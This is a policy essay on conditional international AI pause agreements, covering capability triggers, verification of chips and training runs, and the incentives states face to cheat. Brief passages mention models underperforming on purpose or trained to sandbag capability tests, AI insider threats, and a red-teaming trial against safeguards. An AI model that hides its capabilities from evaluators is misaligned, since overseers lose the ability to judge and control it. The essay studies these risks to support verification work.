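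Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the public version and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) also estimates how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of progress. Progress comes partly from more computing power and partly from better methods. If only the methods speed up, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips for experiments stays the same, researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to about 10 because the easy discoveries are made first. The estimate is rough, but a trigger set at a doubling of researchers' productivity would clearly have been reached much earlier than one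 set at a doubling of the pace of progress.

Google reached a different conclusion about itself. *Gemini 4 Argon*, its October report on its new model, found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

Google and Anthropic may both have been right about their own laboratories in October. But under an agreement like the hypothetical treaty, one company's result would require every company to stop training. Google would have had to stop because of a speed-up at Anthropic, and could have cited its own detailed report against the decision.

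### Forecasts, secrets and self-assessment

Anthropic had a good reason to count expected progress as well as observed progress. It admitted to investors that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished.

Outsiders can check a forecast much less easily than a test score. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. Under a treaty, a leading state that wanted to continue development could simply lower its forecast. Requiring developers to give the panel the forecasts they use for their own planning every quarter would partly address this. A company that buys chips and hires staff based on a forecast would find it costly to falsify, and the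 panel could compare each forecast with what followed.

Secrecy is a harder problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The problem would be worse between rival states, because the evidence most likely to convince the Chinese government that an American laboratory had crossed the threshold is also what Chinese laboratories would most like to copy. METR did secure the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. A treaty panel could likewise publish its verdict with a list of what it had left out, but the other government would still have to trust the panel's members.

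Anthropic also ruled against itself, but the ruling did not oblige it to stop. The policy's plans for that stage include recording critical development work, looking for threats from insiders (human or AI), testing models more thoroughly and publishing reports. The policy also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those on its own. The admission is therefore some evidence, but weak, that a company or a government would be as frank if it meant pausing for a year. Securities law may also have encouraged the admission, since investors can sue a company that hides a known risk when it sells them shares.

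Anthropic also controlled the threshold. In May, METR had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about these risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the last report. The revision may well have been an improvement, but no treaty party would let its rival change the threshold between tests. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was there at Anthropic's invitation, and that it relies on donations and accepts free use of companies' models but no payment. A treaty panel would need a right of entry that did not depend on an invitation.

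### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

In public health, governments have already given one official the power to make this kind of decision. Under the International Health Regulations, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, after hearing a committee of outside experts. If the country where the outbreak began does not agree within 48 hours, the director-general can still declare an emergency with the committee's advice, so the country has no veto.

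Fear of governments' reactions can delay a decision even when nobody vetoes it. Guinea's Ebola outbreak became public in March 2014, and by late June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling the epidemic out of control. The Associated Press later obtained internal documents from early June in which WHO officials resisted declaring an emergency, partly because it might anger the affected countries and damage their economies. The director-general, Margaret Chan, declared one on 8 August, when nearly 1,000 people had died. The epidemic eventually killed more than 11,000. A panel that had to tell the US or Chinese government to stop its leading companies would feel far more pressure than the WHO felt from Guinea.

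In January 2020 the WHO's committee on the new coronavirus split almost evenly over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. Several members thought it was too early, and objected that the rules allowed only a yes or a no. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited a week and declared an emergency on 30 January. By then confirmed cases had risen from 581 to 7,818, partly because more people were being tested. An independent review later concluded that Tedros could have declared the emergency at the first meeting, but it was more critical of governments, many of which did little during February. The declaration obliged them to do almost nothing, since the WHO's recommendations are not binding.

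Tedros faced another split over mpox in July 2022, when nine committee members opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it. He declared one anyway. A single official can make a decision where a six-member council would be deadlocked. States probably tolerate one person having this power because they remain free to ignore the advice that follows. They would be much more careful about choosing and restraining an official who could shut down a training run.

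### Catch limits that follow a formula

Fisheries managers have gone further towards an automatic rule. On the Pacific coast of the United States, the yearly limit on sardines follows from a formula:

catch = (*B* − 150,000) × *f* × 0.87.

Here *B* is the estimated stock in tonnes, *f* is a fraction between 5% and 20% that depends on sea temperature, and 0.87 is the share of the stock assumed to live in American waters. With *f* at 15%, a stock of 400,000 tonnes allows a catch of 32,625 tonnes, and a stock of 200,000 tonnes allows 6,525. At 150,000 tonnes the main fishery closes. In 2015 the estimate fell to about 97,000 tonnes. Managers closed the main fishery that summer, and it stayed closed for at least ten years. Fishermen argued that the survey ships were missing sardines close to the shore, but the formula uses the official estimate.

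International bodies find this harder. In 2008, scientists advised the Atlantic tuna commission to limit the eastern bluefin catch to 15,000 tonnes or less, and the member governments agreed on 22,000. The commission's 2017 rule for northern albacore was meant to prevent such bargaining. The governments adopted it when albacore were plentiful, and its first use raised the catch limit from 28,000 tonnes to 33,600. That does not show whether they would follow the rule if it required a deep cut.

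The most useful feature of these rules is that the limit tightens gradually. The sardine catch has already shrunk a great deal before the fishery closes, so a small error in the estimate changes the limit only slightly. An AI agreement could copy this. Suppose the invented treaty allowed training runs of up to 10²⁸ FLOP when the best score was 120, and lowered the limit tenfold for every 40 points above that. At a score of 158, the limit would be 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and at 163 it would be 8.4 × 10²⁶. The two states would be arguing over a difference of about a quarter in the limit, rather than over whether to pause at all. The drawback is that restrictions would begin earlier, at a score of 120, which makes the agreement less attractive to anyone who doubts the danger.

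Unlike a fishery closure, a pause under an AI agreement needs a separate rule for ending it. The formula used to close a fishery can also be used to reopen it because the fish stock can recover while fishing is stopped, but AI systems do not become less capable during a pause.

### How restrictions could end

Drafters have paid much less attention to this rule. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their terms for ending obligations mostly cover a member that wants to leave. Finke assumes an agreement between China and the NATO countries that limits training compute, and distinguishes a *relaxation condition*, which raises the limit, from a *termination condition*, which ends the agreement.

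The simplest way to end the restrictions is to set a fixed date. Everyone can see when it arrives, and many treaties have one. But a fixed date doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and companies that expect the restrictions to end will prepare for it. If a company doubled its stock of chips every year of a five-year pause, it could train with 32 times as much computing power when the pause ended as when it began.

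A safety standard would address the danger itself. The parties could appoint a council of experts and lift the limit when the council was satisfied that the standard had been met. Finke notes that someone must first decide what to ask the council. If the question is how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over the next 25 years, governments may disagree with the answer or weigh the risks differently, and will be reluctant to hand over the decision. The parties could ask something narrower, such as whether a capable model can withstand every attempt to make it produce harmful output. In a trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system and none of them broke it on all ten test cases, but several people did so within five days when the developers opened the challenge to anyone.

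The parties could also vote on ending the restrictions, and the default would then matter as much as it does at the start. A 3–3 tie would end the invented treaty's pause after a year, while a pause that needed both states' consent to end could go on indefinitely. The WHO compromises by having its emergency recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general renews them with fresh advice from the committee. The Covid-19 emergency lasted more than three years through such renewals. Regular review does not guarantee an end, since the polio emergency, declared in May 2014, was still in force eleven years later.

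Finke expects the limit to rise gradually. If it tripled at each step, the company with 32 times the computing power could use all of it only after the fourth step. Testers could examine the models trained at each level before the parties allowed the next. Mistakes would be smaller, and anyone who pushed a single decision through would gain less from it.

### Who gains from ending too early or too late

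Ending the restrictions early would suit companies that had stockpiled chips and a state that expected to win the AI race. They would get most of the profit, but everyone would share the danger.

Some parties would also benefit if the restrictions ended late. A state that is behind would not fall further behind during the pause. The company that had the best model when the pause began would face no better competitor, so even the leader may come to favour a long pause. Staff at the inspecting organisation would keep their jobs, and a state with a secret project would gain more the longer its rivals paused. Finke warns that if relaxing the limit depended on there being no AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one. People who would have benefited from safe AI, for example through new medicines, would lose most from the delay but have no seat on the council.

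Finke recommends imposing the limit at once and working out the conditions for relaxing it later. A new organisation would have five years to propose those conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties could not agree on its proposals by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This gives researchers time to learn what makes a good safety standard. But the agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree on something else, so a state that wants to resume development need only reject every proposal. Keeping the limit in force until the parties agreed on conditions would remove that incentive, though it would also strengthen any party that wanted the limit to be permanent.

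Finke would also let a party withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. This period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. It is meant to give members time to leave and stay ahead if a country outside the agreement suddenly gets enough chips to catch up. It would protect them much less against a member that already had the data centres and needed only permission to use them.

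## How could states check one another before and after the trigger?

Before the trigger, each state needs to know how capable the other's best AI systems are, including any that companies have not released. After the trigger, each needs to know that the other has stopped the restricted work. Counting chips helps much more with the second task than with the first, because the chips in a data center look the same whether they are running a harmless model or a dangerous one.

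### Finding the chips

Checks before and after the trigger both begin with each state declaring its data centres, the AI chips in each one and their owners. Inspectors then visit, check a random sample of chips against the list, and install cameras so that nobody can move chips out unseen. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI survey of dozens of methods, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that states could have registries and inspections working within a year.

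A state that wanted to cheat would leave some chips off its list, so the other side needs its own count. This is feasible because only a few companies control key steps in the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The other side can start with these companies and use sales, export and customs records to count chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace all but about a million of the rest.

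States can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for very large sites. Customs records also miss smuggled chips. New chips are easier to locate because inspectors can follow each one from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that works, states need to search only for chips sold before the tracking began. Every month of untracked sales adds to the chips they must find, so there is good reason to start tracking before the rest of the agreement is ready.

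Satellites can help find undeclared data centres. Researchers measure a site's computing power in *H100-equivalents*, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which look odd beside a building of 2,000 square metres. Joshua Clymer's automated data centre classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every one below. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

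Electricity records have the same weakness for small sites, and the other state's utilities would have to hand them over. Even a steady load of 10 megawatts might come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. A state that worked hard at concealment could perhaps hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though this would be difficult near the top of that range.

A government can work out the most training compute its rival could have used by counting the rival's chips, but this doesn't show how capable the rival's models are, because a better method can produce a more capable model with the same chips.

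### Seeing models that nobody has released

Outsiders would probably notice if a rival used a very capable model across its economy. Scher and Thiergart point out that cyber operations and AI development would be much harder to see. If the trigger is automated AI research, the model that meets it could therefore be in use for months without any sign outside the company.

Verification therefore requires people inside AI companies. The AI Futures Project proposes embedded auditors who can see roughly what a privileged employee sees. They could learn which unreleased models exist, how staff use them and how a company divides its computing power. For domestic rules, the group thinks interviews, whistleblower protections and harsh penalties might be enough. Between rival states, it expects auditors to need more access and the two governments to have more trouble agreeing on who the auditors are.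 Auditors inside a company also can't observe a government project elsewhere.

Shared testing has an extra difficulty because the developer does not want to hand over the model's weights and the testers do not want to reveal their questions. One solution is a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. It also computes a *hash*, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the weights or the code. If the fingerprint from the test matches one taken where the model normally runs, the testers have examined the right model.

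Scher and Thiergart thought this system would take one to four years to get ready. At the time, Nvidia's version worked on only one chip at a time, and nobody had tested it against the full efforts of a hostile state. Until such a system is ready, inspectors could sit beside the developer's staff and watch the tests. Neither method would reveal a better model kept somewhere else, or a model that was underperforming on purpose.

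Whistleblowers can report on those things. Scher and Thiergart suggest guaranteeing them asylum, giving them reporting channels that can withstand state surveillance, and letting inspectors interview AI staff on neutral ground. States could also track the hundreds or thousands of people who can build frontier models, since a secret project would need some of them. All of this could start within a year. How much it would reveal depends on whether anyone is willing to talk, and members of a small, closely watched team in an authoritarian state may not be.

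### Checking that training has stopped

The crudest way to stop training is to cut the power, which inspectors can confirm from a data centre's electricity use, but this would also cut off everyone who relies on existing models. Most research has therefore gone into ways of letting data centres run finished models while showing that they are not training new ones. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of computing power between training and running models among the things states could check now or soon.

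The quickest of these methods limits the connections between chips. Large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while chips answering users' questions mostly send out text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between pods. They would check cables and switches without needing to see any code. Scher and Thiergart thought this was possible within a year. The slow links would hamper models that produce images or video, and the method may fail if developers learn to train with less communication.

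Its value also depends on the limit it protects. A pod of 128 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take more than 600 years to reach the invented treaty's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but under eight months to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft.

Network taps would collect more evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that connects a group of chips to the outside world. The device would compute hashes of all the data that passes through. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. Inspectors could later pick a moment at random and require the operator to send the original data from that moment to a secure facility, where a mismatched hash would reveal any alteration. The design is schematic, and the paper leaves the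 problem of undeclared chips to others.

The secure facility can then re-run the sampled work to see whether it produces the declared result. Even without cheating, two runs of the same calculation can differ slightly because different hardware rounds numbers differently. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which deals with companies that buy AI services, sets out a check in which stored records must match their hashes exactly but recomputed numbers need only fall within an agreed tolerance. Checkers can test each block of work separately, so they can share the job among many machines.

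States could check a small random sample of a data centre's jobs. If 1% of the jobs are illicit, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are illicit, the chance falls to 26%.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper for MIRI, describes a system that combines taps and re-running. It would use existing types of component and ideally cost less than 1% as much as the hardware it monitors. Each state would repeat the calculations on its own machines and compare the results, so neither would have to trust the other's processors. They would still have to trust the guards and cameras that stop people from tampering with the cables.

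Cankaya leaves open how the parties should interpret a mismatch, which might mean cheating, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. Cheating can go undetected if they excuse every mismatch as a fault, but the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every one as a violation. The two sides would need months of trial runs to learn what ordinary errors look like, and an agreed procedure for investigating the rest.

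Chip-based measures go furthest. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. The processor could record what the chip does, restrict which other chips it communicates with, or shut it down unless an international body renews its licence. This could work even if nobody knew where the chip was. Scher and Thiergart estimated that a version for existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Building the same protection into new AI chips might take three to five years. Al Ramiah and colleagues want any pause to include hardware limits, but they also acknowledge that these limits are not ready.

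Even a perfect check on training may not stop AI progress. A data centre that only runs existing models could use them to do AI research or to produce training data for use after the pause. Cankaya considers using an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to catch, because inspectors have to know what the model was working on, not just that it was running. A pause on automated AI research therefore needs far more intrusive checks than a pause on large training runs.

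The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how long each method would take to prepare.

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss | Time needed, as estimated in late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registries and on-site counts | Number and location of declared chips | Hidden chips | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Sites below about 10 megawatts | Under 1 year |
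| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost anything that staff know | Projects whose staff keep quiet | Under 1 year |
| Tests in a sealed environment | Abilities of the model in use | A better model elsewhere | 1–4 years |
| Limits on links between chips | That separate pods are not training together | Smaller runs inside one pod | Under 1 year |
| Patterns of power use, matched to known work | That chips are doing their usual work | Well-disguised training | Under 2 years |
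| Re-running samples | That declared work took place | Work on undeclared chips | 1–5 years |
| Secure processors | What each fitted chip is doing | Chips without the device | 2–5 years |

In August 2026, IFP judged that none of the advanced verification technologies was mature and reported that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world were working on them. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people met to plan how to get the technologies ready. Hardware is another obstacle, because researchers need some they are allowed to break, and a single rack of the newest AI chips can cost more than $3 million.

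### How much could a hidden stock of chips do?

Suppose one state in the invented treaty owns 2 million chips, each able to sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. It hides 1.5% of them, the share that Plan A's authors expect inspectors to miss, and declares the rest. The hidden 30,000 chips would reach the pause's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in

10²⁷ / (30,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 8.3 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 32 months.

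This assumes that the chips work without interruption, that the state has enough staff, data and electricity, and that spreading the chips over several sites doesn't slow them down. If slow links between the sites halved the chips' speed, the run would take more than five years.

The calculation also assumes that training methods do not improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year, as Scher and colleagues estimate it has in the past, a cheater could finish sooner by waiting before training. With 30,000 chips, the fastest plan is to wait about a year and then train for 11 months. The resulting model would be as capable as one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP at the start of the pause, and would be ready after 23 months instead of 32.

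| Hidden share | Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | Time to equal ability if methods improve | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 95 months | 35 months | 3 days |
| 1.5% | 30,000 | 32 months | 23 months | 1 day |
| 5% | 100,000 | 9.5 months | 9.5 months | 7 hours |

Inspectors could miss a few sites of 10,000 chips and still enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, but missing even one could let a state break MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. MIRI's draft would therefore require monitoring of every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, although 16 of them cost only about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed here, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

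Plan A's estimate for a secret project of this size is much longer, at more than a decade, because it covers the time needed to gain a decisive lead. A single training run at the limit breaks the treaty but does not by itself give a state that lead.

The 1.97 million declared chips are the more urgent problem, because together they could complete the forbidden run in about two weeks. If inspectors could account for 98% of those chips' working time, the unexplained 2% would equal the full-time work of more than 39,000 chips, which is more than the state had hidden. Some gap is hard to avoid even with an honest operator, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP actually uses 1.5 × 10²⁵.

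### Should the advanced tools come first?

The emergency deal in "The Scramble" would rely on spies, satellites and inspectors. "The Scramble" argues that too many of the hundred or so people in the field are working on elaborate hardware and cryptography that a government would not trust on the first day. Those tools could come once the three-month interim deal was in place, when new money and staff would expand the workforce, perhaps a hundred or a thousand times. Until then, researchers should prepare what officials could use immediately, such as inspection protocols and ways of accounting for chips.

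The AI Futures Project wants governments to develop network taps and other hardware-based checks now. It thinks auditors and software would be enough inside one country, because a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres. A state might tamper with its own, and could also interfere with equipment before delivery. The group especially wants equipment that would let existing chips run models but not train them, so that countries would not have to switch most of them off. IFP similarly warns that without better verification, a plan to pace AI could turn into a plan to halt it.

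The worked example supports "The Scramble" on hidden chips. Even 100,000 hidden chips would need more than nine months to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, so a three-month deal could hold even if the governments had quite poor intelligence about each other. The example supports the AI Futures Project on declared chips, because they could exceed the same limit in two weeks. Spies and satellites can't tell whether those chips are being used for training, so the governments would have to either send in inspectors who could read the code or turn the chips off.

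Three months is also too short to develop, test and install most of the missing equipment, however much governments spend. Taps and limits on links between chips deserve early work because technicians can add them to existing data centres. Secure processors built into new chips can wait because they would arrive too late for a first deal. "The Scramble" already lists some technical tools for proving what chips are running as urgent work, so this plan is less of a compromise than it may seem.

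### What else would the inspectors learn?

Better equipment may not be enough, because states refuse inspections for reasons other than wanting to cheat. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage. When no level of openness satisfies both conditions, the states go on arming, even if each would prefer a deal.

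Their model shows how much monitoring the first requirement demands. Leaving out the discount for a short delay, a state complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to cheat succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *G* is what a cheating state gains from success, *k* is the cost of trying, and *S* is the benefit of the deal, which a cheating state stands to lose. If λ is 10%, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1, then to deter cheating the other side must detect at least a third of attempts when success is worth 50, and at least 89% when it is worth 100.

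The second requirement limits how open a state can be, and the limit depends on which other secrets it keeps in the same place. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s, but it still obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War, when most agreements covered weapons that each side could watch from outside.

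Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, extend the argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. They examined 24 such technologies and found that agreements almost always failed when the military version was hard to tell from the civilian one and the technology was widespread in both the economy and the armed forces. They expect AI to fall in this "dead zone". Military and civilian nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology is isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector at a power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

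AI is harder to inspect safely than a nuclear reactor because the thing to be inspected is often itself the secret. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and an inspector who merely remembers a new training method could save a rival months of work. The leading state has more to lose from such leaks, and the most to lose just before the trigger, when its newest model is the one the other side most needs to examine.

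Vaynman and Volpe's argument that the obstacles are insurmountable is weaker against a limit on all large training runs. Inspectors wouldn't have to tell military models from civilian ones, since the limit applies to both. Network taps and re-running also aim to confirm a single fact, such as that no training took place, without showing inspectors the weights. States could put fewer secrets at risk by keeping AI data centres away from military sites, as Scher and Thiergart advise. IFP lists a more ambitious remedy, in which an AI system examines the sensitive material, gives a short answer and has its memory wiped. Both states would have to trust that system, which they currently have little reason to do.

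The trade-off is therefore worse before the trigger than after it. A government can show that its chips are not training without revealing much about its models, but it has to let someone test its best model to show how capable that model is. Plan A would make this easier by requiring companies to publish their research, which would leave inspectors fewer methods to steal, but the leading state would be giving those methods away. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate how others use such technologies instead of whether they possess them, but they accept that a response would then come only after the damage. That is too late for a system that people might be unable to shut down.

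### What has to be in place from the first day

A conditional agreement needs a declaration of chips and data centres, along with tracking of every new chip from the factory. Although governments can negotiate a pause quickly in an emergency, they can't quickly trace several million chips. The agreement should also protect whistleblowers from the start, since this is inexpensive and is one of the few ways to learn of a secret project too small for satellites to find.

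The largest declared data centres also need working monitoring equipment before the trigger, even if it only collects hashes. Installing it after the determination would take longer than the two weeks in which the chips there could complete a forbidden run. If governments won't accept the equipment in advance, they should at least agree that any large site without it must switch off its AI chips on the day the pause begins. That would give companies a strong reason to install it voluntarily.

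Governments will resist regular testing of unreleased models more than any other obligation, but a capability threshold is impossible without it. Two states that agreed to everything else could still enforce a limit on training compute, but they could not base a pause on what AI can do, because each would have to trust the other's claims about its own models.

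## Why would a state cheat as the trigger comes near, and what would stop it?

Inspections deter a state from cheating only if it expects to lose more by getting caught than it would gain by getting away with it, given the odds of each. Cheating becomes more tempting as AI approaches the trigger, because each further step in capability is worth more and the coming pause will lock in every state's position for a year or longer.

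### Five temptations, three of them legal

A pause leaves existing models in use, so a company can keep using any model it finishes before the determination. In the invented treaty, the council has thirty days to confirm a score above 160. A company three weeks from completing a large training run would hurry to finish it, and its rivals would do the same, so development would speed up in the month when the parties were most worried. The superpowers rushed warhead tests in the same way before their 1974 test limit took effect. Drafters could date the pause from the day of the test, so that any run still under way that day must stop. This would prevent a rush after the test, but companies could still rush before it.

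States could also stockpile chips, since most draft agreements limit training but not chip purchases. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that computing power might grow ten- or a hundredfold while a deal lasted. As a result, he said, a country that was one year from superintelligence when the deal began in 2029 might be only a month away if the deal collapsed in 2033.

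A company might also avoid the trigger by dividing the work among several models. The invented treaty tests one model at a time, so a company could build three specialised models that each complete 80 of the 200 jobs and together complete all 200. The company would then have an automated researcher, even though no single model came near the threshold of 160 jobs.

These three tactics break no rule, so inspectors have nothing to find. The other two are violations. A state can hide a result that would start the pause, by keeping a model from the testers or training it to underperform. It can also keep developing AI in secret after the others have stopped, which is the most tempting of the five because its rivals are no longer advancing.

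### Chips designed to fit under a limit

American export controls show how quickly a company can adapt to a published threshold. On 7 October 2022, the US government restricted sales to China of AI chips that were both very fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. By early November, Chinese sellers were advertising a variant called the A800, the first reported American chip made to comply with the new rule, according to Reuters' *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls* reported that its data rate was 400 gigabytes a second, and Nvidia said that nobody could reprogram it to go faster. The company later made a similar version of its next chip, the H100, called the H800. Nvidia had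 good reason to adapt, since the controls threatened to cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue (Fortune, 2023).

Nvidia had broken no law. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, came to believe such chips could be nearly as good for training AI models. The bureau closed the gap a year later with its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). By then Chinese companies had been buying the chips legally for months. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

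The new rule dropped the data rate. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old limit on total performance or a new one on *performance density*, which is roughly a chip's performance per unit of area. Export Compliance Daily reported that officials wanted to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. The Bureau of Industry and Security also required exporters to notify it before selling certain chips just below the limit.

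An AI agreement could copy both changes. Its test could cover everything a company's models can do together, which would catch the three specialists. It could also send the testers back within days if any model scored between 140 and 160. The parties could not copy the timetable, because a year's delay in closing a loophole might be longer than the whole safety margin.

### When does cheating pay?

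For the two real violations, the basic condition is simple. Let *G* be what a state gains, compared with complying, if it cheats and nobody finds out in time. Let *L* be what it loses, again compared with complying, if the others catch it in time. If the chance of timely detection is *p*, cheating brings an average of (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*. The state complies only if this is negative, which means

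*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose *L* is 6. When *G* is 4, the other side must catch more than 40% of attempts to cheat. If *G* rises to 9 as AI nears the trigger, the other side must catch more than 60%.

| Gain if missed (*G*) | Loss if caught (*L*) | Chance of timely detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 40% |
| 9 | 6 | 60% |
| 24 | 6 | 80% |
| 54 | 6 | 90% |

Detection rates of 80% or 90% are hard to achieve when inspectors have to find a few thousand chips in a large country. The drafters can also try to reduce *G* or raise *L*, and most proposed remedies do one or the other. Detection has to be timely, because inspectors who discover a secret project after it has gained a decisive lead have not deterred it.

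### How long could a pause hold?

The faster a cheating state can move, the less time the other side has. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, models this together with the incentive to cheat. In its scenario, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to pause for 36 months.

The follower makes progress through its own research and through *diffusion*, meaning ideas that reach it from the leader through publications, leaks or copying. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs longer than six months to draw level. When the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

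*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If diffusion closes 13% of the gap a month and at first supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress, then *u* is 4 and *T* is about 12 months.

If the follower cheats, the leader has to notice and restart within those 12 months. The leader's *response window* is the time it has to respond to a secret advance before the advance becomes decisive. It equals the catch-up time minus the time needed to restart.

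The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both sides keep installing chips. A secret project that starts later has more computing power and closes the same gap between the two countries' models faster. In Gan's main example, the stock of chips doubles every six months, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

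Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when the window is shorter. Gan assigns invented values to the outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race, and a country that breaks out undetected gets 3.2. If the other country catches it in time, both race. Cheating therefore gains a country 0.7 (*G*) if it goes undetected and loses it 1.5 (*L*) if it is caught in time, so the chance of timely detection must be at least 0.7 / 2.2, or 32%, to deter it. If inspectors would uncover a secret project at an average rate of *m* per month, their chance of doing so within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *m* is at least 0.383 / *w*. With a 12-month window, inspectors could take up to 31 months on average to find a secret project and still deter one. With a 5.7-month window, they could take no more than 15 months.

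Each country pays 27 × *m* for monitoring and gains only 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing. If monitoring costs it more than 1.5, the country would rather have no agreement.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Left over compared with racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
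| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The surplus runs out at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.9 months. If Gan's numbers applied to the invented treaty, the parties would find it worth renewing after the first year but not after the second.

Cooperation lasts longer, until month 25.5, if the agreement also commits the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. The model no longer applies by then, because so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheating follower could catch up. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out an agreement from the first day.

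### How seriously to take the dates

The decimals suggest more precision than the model has. Gan calls the values illustrative, and no evidence supports the figures for what each country stands to win or lose. The 12-month catch-up time is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan works backwards from it to conclude that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. Kokotajlo also thinks much of China's progress comes from American work, but the two estimates share a source, so they should not count as independent evidence.

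Some of the assumptions move the date a great deal:

- If restarting takes the leader two months, cooperation holds only until month 10.9.
- If chips double every three months instead of six, the date is also month 10.9.
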